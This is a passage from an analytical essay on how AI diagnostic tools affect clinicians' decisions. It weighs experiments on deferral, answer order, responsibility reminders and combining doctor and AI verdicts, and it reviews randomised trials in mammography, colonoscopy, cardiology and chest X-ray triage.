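| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong scores removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Wrong scores for patients with pneumonia were low, which gave clinicians a reason to withhold antibiotics. But clinicians who saw only the deferral message withheld needed treatment just as often as those who saw the wrong scores.

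Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. Before seeing the model's output, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may have clicked through without taking this in. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores made the other causes come to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and forget that the patient could have both. Clinicians who saw the deferral message made fewer false-positive diagnoses and missed more cases than they had without the model, which fits this account.

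The evidence is weaker for missed diagnoses than for undertreatment. The rise from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant, and overall diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified primary outcome, returned almost to the unaided level. The patients without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the change. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

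A real tool cannot identify which of its predictions are wrong, so it would have to hide the uncertain ones. A missing result would then be informative. Suppose that 15% of patients have a disease and a calibrated tool hides every probability between 20% and 60%. Patients with a hidden result are then at higher risk than average, and a doctor who is reassured by the missing result adjusts her estimate in the wrong direction. The tool could display the range instead, but that would amount to showing a rough score, and the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment handled intermediate probabilities badly.

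### Whose opinion comes first

If the doctor records her diagnosis before seeing the tool's output, the tool cannot influence her first reading, but she may then be reluctant to change her mind. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in the X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI results with the image, while the other recorded provisional diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the results.

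The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start gained only slightly, although the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also accepted more of its errors. Answering first took no extra time. The researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed, and the order may matter less on easier ones.

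A randomised trial with 70 doctors found no clear difference in overall performance between the two orders. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing its source, and the marks covered the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The percentages below are therefore marks, not the share of cases the doctors diagnosed correctly.

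| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources, such as reference websites | 75% |
| Doctors with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

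Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers. The AI's score (given as 90% in the paper's abstract) is based on only 30 answers. The model is also old, since the doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who then used the AI as a second opinion. Their improvement may be partly due to looking at the case a second time. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

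When the doctor went first, her answers also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where she went first, compared with 3% of those where the AI went first. A second opinion produced this way partly repeats the first, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answers would avoid the problem.

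An earlier trial had tested ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases and found no significant benefit to doctors. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their instructions. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in theirs, so greater familiarity may also have helped.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

A doctor's willingness to revise her diagnosis may depend on who is held responsible for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians and ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. The physicians gave a diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own if the two differed.

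The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. One group read that they were fully responsible for the decision, and another that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group, which the paper calls "dynamic", saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received no such intervention.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
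|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% |

The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The drop in the equal-responsibility group was not significant. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

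One reason to wait for a replication is that each group had only 24 physicians. The equal and dynamic groups also revised their diagnoses about equally often, so the large difference between them would have to come from which diagnoses they changed. The results for confidence are also hard to believe. The paper defines its measure as the gap between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the diagnosis was right (1) or wrong (0), and reports an average gap of 0.04 in the dynamic group. If that average is over individual cases, these physicians had almost no confidence in the 28% of diagnoses they got wrong, yet submitted them. The reported figure may instead compare average confidence with average accuracy, which would make a small gap much easier to achieve.

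Even if the effect is real, it may fade, because ten reminders in one sitting are easier to take seriously than ten a day for a year.

### Combining independent verdicts

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" so that doctors don't have to weigh the AI's advice. A doctor and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise a second doctor, who also works without AI advice, decides. The result is the majority verdict of two doctors and one AI system.

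Let p_H be the accuracy of each doctor and p_AI that of the AI. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both doctors are right, and in the third, the first doctor is wrong but the AI and the second doctor are right. If the AI and both doctors are each right 80% of the time, the terms are 64%, 12.8% and 12.8%, for a total of 89.6%.

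For a doctor who sees the AI's advice, let h be the chance that she adopts correct advice that contradicts her own verdict, and w the chance that she adopts wrong advice that does. Her accuracy is

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − w) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × h

To match the tree when everyone is 80% accurate, she would have to adopt correct advice 60 percentage points more often than wrong advice. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, a difference of 14 points. At those rates, the formula gives an accuracy of about 82%.

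The team compared the two approaches on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. Four of the datasets were medical, and six covered other subjects, such as fake videos and hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall, but the gains in the medical datasets were mostly smaller.

| Medical dataset | Gain over AI advice, in percentage points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second doctor |
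|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

In the larger skin cancer study, clinicians were no more accurate with explanations of the AI's reasoning than with plain advice, and the tree was still about 3 points better.

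The tree did better because the second person often agreed with the AI when it was right. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the AI was wrong and the first person right in about 13. The second person was right in 71% of the 21 cases but only 47% of the 13, so the tree reached the right verdict in about 21 of these 34 disagreements. People who received advice reached the right verdict in about 17 or 18. If errors were independent, the second person would have been right equally often in both groups. The gap between 71% and 47% suggests that people also find it hard to judge the cases the AI gets wrong.

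The tree therefore depends on an accurate AI system. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and this result could reverse in a new hospital where the AI performs worse.

The comparison also favours the tree in one respect, because the tree uses on average between 1.20 and 1.35 doctors per medical case instead of one. The team did not test what a second doctor would have added to the advice approach. They also simulated the tiebreaks, by pairing judgments that people had made separately and without knowing that anyone disagreed. As in simulations of deferral, a doctor who receives only the disputed cases may judge them differently.

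### Missed diagnoses when the verdicts disagree

Accuracy weights missed diagnoses and false alarms equally, but the rule for settling disagreements can reduce one while increasing the other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two simpler rules: act if either the doctor or the tool is positive, or act only if both are. The table applies these rules and the tree to the 10,000-patient cohort, of whom 100 are sick. The tool is at setting A, and each doctor has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%). The middle columns assume independent errors. The last column uses the earlier example, in which half of the sick patients are hard to diagnose and everyone tends to miss the same ones.

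| Rule | Missed diagnoses | False alarms | Missed diagnoses if the same patients are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, or the tool, alone | 20 | 495 | 20 |
| Act if either is positive | 4 | 965 | 6 |
| Act only if both are positive | 36 | 25 | 34 |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 10 | 72 | 14 |

Acting when either verdict is positive misses the fewest patients. But it causes about 140 more false alarms than the tree for each extra patient it finds, so it makes sense only when false alarms have very minor consequences. Acting only when both are positive misses nearly twice as many patients as a doctor working alone. The tree reduces both misses and false alarms, but it requires about 970 second readings, and overlapping errors take away part of the benefit.

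Berger's data on misses are consistent with the table. In all ten datasets, the tree found a larger share of the true positives than people with advice did, but it was better at recognising true negatives in only five.

Still, the tree can overrule a doctor who was right. If the first doctor finds a cancer that the AI missed, her finding counts only if the second doctor sees it too. A hospital more worried about misses could accept every positive verdict from the first doctor and call in the second only when the tool flags a patient the first has cleared. If errors are independent, this would miss 7 patients in the cohort and raise about 520 false alarms. The GEMINI breast-screening study used a similar arrangement.

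### Comparisons with the better of the two

Most experiments compare doctors who have a tool with doctors who don't, and usually find that the tool helps. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82% without AI, and 79% and 87% with it. However, the tools might have been even more accurate without the clinicians.

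*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. People using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations of performance. However, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For choices among fixed options, which include many diagnostic decisions, this shortfall was 0.27.

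The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference.

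In seven clinical experiments analysed by Campagner and colleagues, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. If the final decision always follows one of the two diagnoses, final decisions can be more accurate than both the doctor's initial diagnoses and the AI's only if two conditions hold. The doctor must be right more than half the time when she keeps her own diagnosis against the AI's, and the AI must be right more than half the time when she switches to its diagnosis.

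Doctors and the AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven experiments. In two of these, the doctors were initially more accurate than the AI, and in the third the two were about equally accurate. In the other four experiments, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors failed to meet the first condition. For example, when doctors disagreed with the AI about knee scans, they kept their own answer 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases. They switched to the AI's answer 67 times and were right in 46.

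In all four of Campagner and colleagues' experiments, doctors rejected correct advice and stayed wrong at least five times as often as they gave up a correct verdict for wrong advice. For knee scans, the first happened 238 times and the second 21 times. These counts suggest automation neglect rather than what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages doctors from correcting its errors. Berger similarly found that people adopted only a third of the correct advice that contradicted them.

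The pooled shortfall of 0.23 is a poor estimate of what would happen in any particular hospital, because the experiments varied widely and many used students or people recruited online. The performance measures often combined missed diagnoses with false alarms. The benchmark is also slightly too high because it is the better of two noisy results. Where a hospital is not allowed to let the AI decide alone, the comparison with unaided doctors matters more.

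Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

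Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found a gain of 0.22 over whichever of the two did better alone when researchers divided the work in advance, but only three experiments had done this and the gain was not statistically significant.

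## Randomised trials in clinical practice

A randomised trial tests the tool in ordinary care, unlike an experiment with stored cases, and the patients whose doctors use it are chosen at random. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them probably comes from the tool or from something else the researchers changed along with it.

A trial's endpoint, the result that researchers compare between the groups, also affects what the trial can establish. Some trials count the cases that doctors detect. Others count diseases diagnosed later in patients whom doctors had cleared. A few count deaths, heart attacks or other harms that a better diagnosis should prevent. A tool may help doctors detect more cases without reducing these harms.

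### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, the program that scores mammograms up to 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that in the AI group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on any marks only after reading the images.

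A second threshold, at 9.8, picked out roughly the highest-scoring 1% of examinations. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

The table combines Hernström's figures with results from two years of following the women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancers in the table are those found after a clear screening result.

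| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms. If they had only been recalling women more readily, they would have raised far more false alarms, so they were also better at telling cancers from harmless findings.

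They did this with 44.2% fewer readings. Nobody measured the time saved, but in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an earlier report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

The earlier report also breaks down the AI group's results by score.

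| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The examinations that scored 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers the radiologists found, so a second reader had far more cancers to find among them than among the rest.

If the programme had used the scores to rule out cancer and left examinations that scored 1 to 7 unread, it would have avoided about 30,000 of its 46,345 readings and missed at most six of the 244 cancers it found. But those examinations may have contained other cancers that the single radiologist missed.

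Radiologists often overruled the tool. Of the 490 women in the top group, they recalled only 189, and 136 of those had cancer. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-alarm rate as a sign that the tool had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate does not measure the opposite error, in which a low score reassures a radiologist who would otherwise have recalled the woman. Some of those errors would be discovered only later, as interval cancers.

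### Why interval cancers are a better measure of misses

The cancer registry records interval cancers in both groups, so the count does not depend on whom the radiologists sent for a biopsy. These cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

Radiologists miss some interval cancers, but others grow quickly after the screen or cannot be seen on a mammogram, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If better reading can catch only those, even a perfect reader would leave at least 70% of interval cancers undetected.

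The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable guide to how many are missed. Some of the cancers found would never have caused symptoms (overdiagnosis), and others could have waited until the next round without harm. Finding more of either kind raises the detection rate but does not prevent any late diagnoses.

Sensitivity has the same weakness, because the MASAI team calculated it as the share of all known cancers that screening had found. That was 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without, according to the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). If the tool had prevented no interval cancers, the AI group would have had 93, the same as the control group, and its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes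 from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

Randomisation should have made the groups alike, yet doctors diagnosed 65 fewer cancers in the control group than in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The control group probably had a similar number of cancers, some of them still undiagnosed after two years. Many of those would have been found at a later screen, and others might never have been diagnosed.

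Interval cancers fell by 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference of 11 cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, given how many readings the tool would save, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The result supports using the tool in place of most second readings, but it does not establish that the tool prevents interval cancers.

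The press release published by ecancer says that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years. The AI group did have fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). However, Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

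If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly eleven times as many as MASAI enrolled.

### Separating the tool from the new routine

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening that differed in more than the use of software. In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's images. The radiologists saw each woman's score before reading her images, saw marks on some images and were instructed to recall the women with the highest scores. The trial had no group in which two radiologists used the marks alone, or in which one radiologist saw only the score, so it cannot show which change mattered.

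Removing the second reader probably caused some cancers to be missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Readers still found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, so the other changes must have more than made up for the lost readings.

The visible score may have contributed as much as the marks. Lång and colleagues showed it to the radiologists hoping that they would recall fewer women with low scores, among whom cancer is rare, and more women with high scores. This is a rational use of prevalence, but it means that the same software might help less in a programme that hides the score until the radiologist has decided. Hernström and colleagues mention two non-randomised studies, with different software and routines, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4%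 to 5%.

Radiologists' growing experience with the tool may also have contributed. The increase in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. The published totals imply that, among the remaining women, radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with the tool and 4.6 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to read with the tool and trusted it more after seeing its flags confirmed. However, the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the change.

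Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the examinations in one Swedish unit that used one make of X-ray machine. They knew which group each woman was in because they could see whether her examination had a score. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, which should have prevented the keenest users of the tool from choosing its cases. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports Lång as saying that the team plans further analyses to isolate the AI's effect on the radiologists.

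### Small and large growths in the bowel

Trials in colonoscopy test the software's marks more directly, because the doctor sees them while she is still examining the patient. She passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks possible growths on the live video when their scores pass its built-in threshold. The doctor then looks more closely and decides whether to remove them.

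Sánchez describes a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients. The endpoint was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it.

| Adenomas | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Up to 5 mm | 26.5% | 33.7% |
| 6 to 9 mm | 5.8% | 10.6% |

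The increases in both size groups were statistically significant. If the researchers counted each patient once, by the largest adenoma, then 8.1% of patients examined without the software and 10.5% of those examined with it had an adenoma of 10 mm or more. In a trial of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Larger adenomas are more likely to contain cancer or turn into it. Doctors already find most of the large ones, which are easier to see, so the software mainly helps them find small ones. Removing a small adenoma may prevent a cancer many years later, but most small adenomas would never become cancer. Patients still have them removed, and often have further colonoscopies to check for new growths. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

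A higher detection rate is evidence that doctors had been overlooking real growths. The marks helped them find more, but it is unknown how many cancers this will prevent.

### Probabilities for suspected heart attacks

RAPIDx AI, a trial in South Australia, had a harder endpoint. It tested a tool for emergency department patients with a suspected heart problem who have a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin can be raised by a type 1 heart attack, in which a fatty deposit in an artery ruptures, but also by kidney disease, a severe infection or hard exercise.

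The tool gave doctors detailed information rather than a yes-or-no flag, and left the decision to them. They saw the probability of each type of heart injury, an estimate of the patient's outlook and recommendations for treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024).

The researchers randomised 12 hospitals instead of individual patients, because doctors who had used the tool for one patient might have applied what they learned to the next. Six of the hospitals received the tool. The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause. Over six months, 26.0% of patients in hospitals with the tool and 26.4% in the other hospitals died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a heart or circulation problem.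 The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events over time, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14).

The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department does not* (2024) reports that doctors treated patients differently in hospitals with the tool. Among patients whom the tool did not classify as having a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% had coronary angiography in those hospitals, compared with 9.4% in hospitals without it. This procedure, in which a tube is threaded into the heart's arteries, has not been shown to benefit such patients. Among patients whom the tool did classify as having a type 1 heart attack, 82% received a statin in hospitals with the tool, compared with 68% in the others.

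These changes were too small to affect the endpoint much. Only 303 patients in the hospitals with the tool had a type 1 classification, so the higher rate of statin use meant about 42 extra patients on statins. Even under the generous assumption that the drug spared one in ten of them an event within six months, there would have been about four fewer events among roughly 400.

The fall in angiography meant that about 50 patients avoided an invasive procedure. It would not be expected to reduce heart attacks, and an unchanged rate of later events is a good result for these patients. Doctors also discharged patients safely, since 0.86% of those sent home from hospitals with the tool died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of those from other hospitals.

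Among all 14,131 patients who had the blood test, the same outcome occurred in 9.4% of those in hospitals with the tool and 10.4% of those in the others, which suggests a possible benefit. Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes among patients with suspected* (2024) gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.62 to 1.03), which was not significant. There was a significant difference using the win ratio, a second method that compares pairs of patients and prioritises the most serious events.

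This is weak evidence for the tool. With only six hospitals in each group, differences between the hospitals or their patients could easily produce such a gap. The apparent benefit was also smaller among patients with raised troponin than in the whole population, even though their results are the hardest to interpret and the tool should have helped them most.

The trial also had fewer patients and shorter follow-up than its published design. *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for 20,000 patients and an outcome at 12 months. That plan would have given a better chance of detecting a small benefit, though the main result gives little reason to expect a large one.

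### Faster reports, same wait for a diagnosis

A tool can also change when a doctor looks at an image. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays up the queue would speed the diagnosis of lung cancer. The analysis included 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five English hospital trusts.

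A commercial program, qXR, checked every X-ray and marked any suspected abnormalities, and the staff who wrote the reports could see the marks in both groups. On randomly chosen days, the program also sent a notice to the work list for each X-ray with a suspected abnormality, so that staff could report it first. The trial therefore tested only the effect of the notices and cannot show whether the marks helped staff find cancers.

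| Median time from the X-ray | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, which explains why the median time to a scan is longer than the time to a diagnosis. But among scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median was also the same in both groups, at eight days. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

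Low power does not convincingly explain the result. Woznitza and colleagues planned for 265 cancers in each group, enough to detect a difference of ten days, and the groups had 269 and 289. The confidence interval runs from diagnosis times 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a modest benefit is still possible but a large one is not.

The main delays came after the X-ray report. Saving 13 hours on the report makes little difference if patients then have to queue separately for the scan, the specialist appointment and the biopsy. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 241 patients with the notice and 236 without it were scanned that quickly.

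An earlier trial by members of the same team changed more of the process. Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately, and patients with suspicious findings could have a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the contrast between the two trials suggests that flagging X-rays quickly speeds up diagnosis only if a CT scanner is available soon afterwards.

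Patients also waited longer for a diagnosis when the program classified an X-ray as abnormal but the human report classified it as normal. This happened to 53 of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer during the study. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both classified the X-ray as abnormal. These 53 X-rays may not all show cancers that the readers missed, because the program could have flagged something else. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the readers.

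The program's findings differed from the report for 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, and specialists reviewed 26,505 of these. They found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%, most often a minor finding for the general practitioner. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, or 24%, but that figure appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

### Alerts during treatment

AI Consult, a tool built on a language model, checks the clinician's notes for possible mistakes at several points during a patient's visit. In the version that OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health described in 2025, a green signal meant that the tool had found no problems, and a yellow signal came with advice that the clinician could ignore. A red signal interrupted the clinician, who had to view the advice before continuing. The trigger was the model's assessment that something might be unsafe,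 rather than a probability of disease.

A randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, published in 2026, included more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but their patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. This is unsurprising in primary care, where most patients recover within days whatever the clinician does. A better prescription for a mild infection is useful, but it will rarely prevent serious harm.

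*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan in which an alert appeared to reduce deaths. An AI model estimated each patient's risk of death from their electrocardiogram, and doctors in the intervention group received a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

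The benefit came mainly from patients with high-risk tracings, who also received more intensive care when their doctors had the warning. This makes the result more believable, since the alert changed the care of patients in immediate danger. However, the upper limit of the interval is very close to 1. The model also predicted death rather than a particular disease, so the trial provides little evidence about missed diagnoses. Other hospitals may respond to such warnings differently.

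### Why finding more disease may not change outcomes

Even a tool that halves the number of missed diagnoses may reduce deaths by too little for any trial to detect. Suppose the disease in the earlier 10,000-patient cohort is a clot in a deep vein. In Habbema's example, such clots kill 10% of untreated patients and 2% of treated patients. If doctors miss 20 of the 100 clots on their own and 10 with the tool, clot deaths fall from 3.6 to 2.8 per 10,000 patients.

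A trial would need about 780,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that fall. If it counted deaths from all causes, and 1% of the patients died during the trial, each group would need about 24 million. This calculation leaves out any harm from extra false alarms, which could cancel part of the benefit.

Researchers have good reasons to measure outcomes that occur before death, such as detection or interval cancers. A trial that finds no difference in deaths may be too small to tell a useful tool from a useless one. The width of the confidence interval helps to show whether it was too small. The RAPIDx AI trial largely rules out a reduction of more than 14% in its combined outcome, but a smaller reduction could still matter to patients.

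An accurate diagnosis may not help a patient if it comes too late, if no effective treatment exists or if she would have received the same treatment without it. In the clot example, every patient whose clot the doctor detects gets a drug that cuts the risk of death by four-fifths. Few diseases have a treatment that helps so much so quickly.

Overdiagnosis can make the effect on detection look better than the effect on health. It is a particular concern for in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct or gland where they began and may never do so. Lång and colleagues cite a study of older mammography software in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, a statistically non-significant increase, without a parallel rise in invasive cancers.

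The MASAI results are less worrying. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Each group had three cases of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the grade least likely to become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues argue from this that most of the extra cancers detected were clinically relevant.

The extra invasive cancers give some reason for caution, because the largest increase was in grade I tumours, which usually grow slowly. The AI group had 100 of these and the control group had 67, a difference that accounts for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. Grade III tumours, the fastest-growing, increased only from 29 in the control group to 35 in the AI group. Finding a slow-growing tumour early may spare a woman more extensive surgery, but it may also lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused her problems.

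Later screening rounds could help to show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the tool mostly brought forward diagnoses that women would have received anyway, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in those rounds, and the difference between the two groups' totals should shrink. If the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the AI group's total would stay higher. The comparison will be clearest if both groups have the same kind of screening in those rounds, because a control group that started using the tool would soon have overdiagnosed cancers too.

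## Records from hospitals and screening programmes

Once a tool is in routine use, hospitals and screening programmes record what it flagged, what doctors decided and which patients later turned out to have the disease. These records show how the tool performs at ordinary prevalence and workload, after doctors have had months or years to form habits in using it. They can also cover far more patients than a trial.

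In these records, nobody assigned patients at random to be examined with or without the tool. If doctors choose when to use it, the patients they examine with it may be healthier or sicker than the rest. If a hospital compares the years before and after it bought the tool, new scanners or a change in which patients attend can look like effects of the tool. A missed disease enters the records only if someone finds it later, so the count of missed diagnoses is always incomplete.

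### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early evidence for it. Some studies measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In others, radiologists recorded a verdict before and after seeing the marks. The most optimistic view was that CAD would raise the sensitivity of screening by 20%.

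Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

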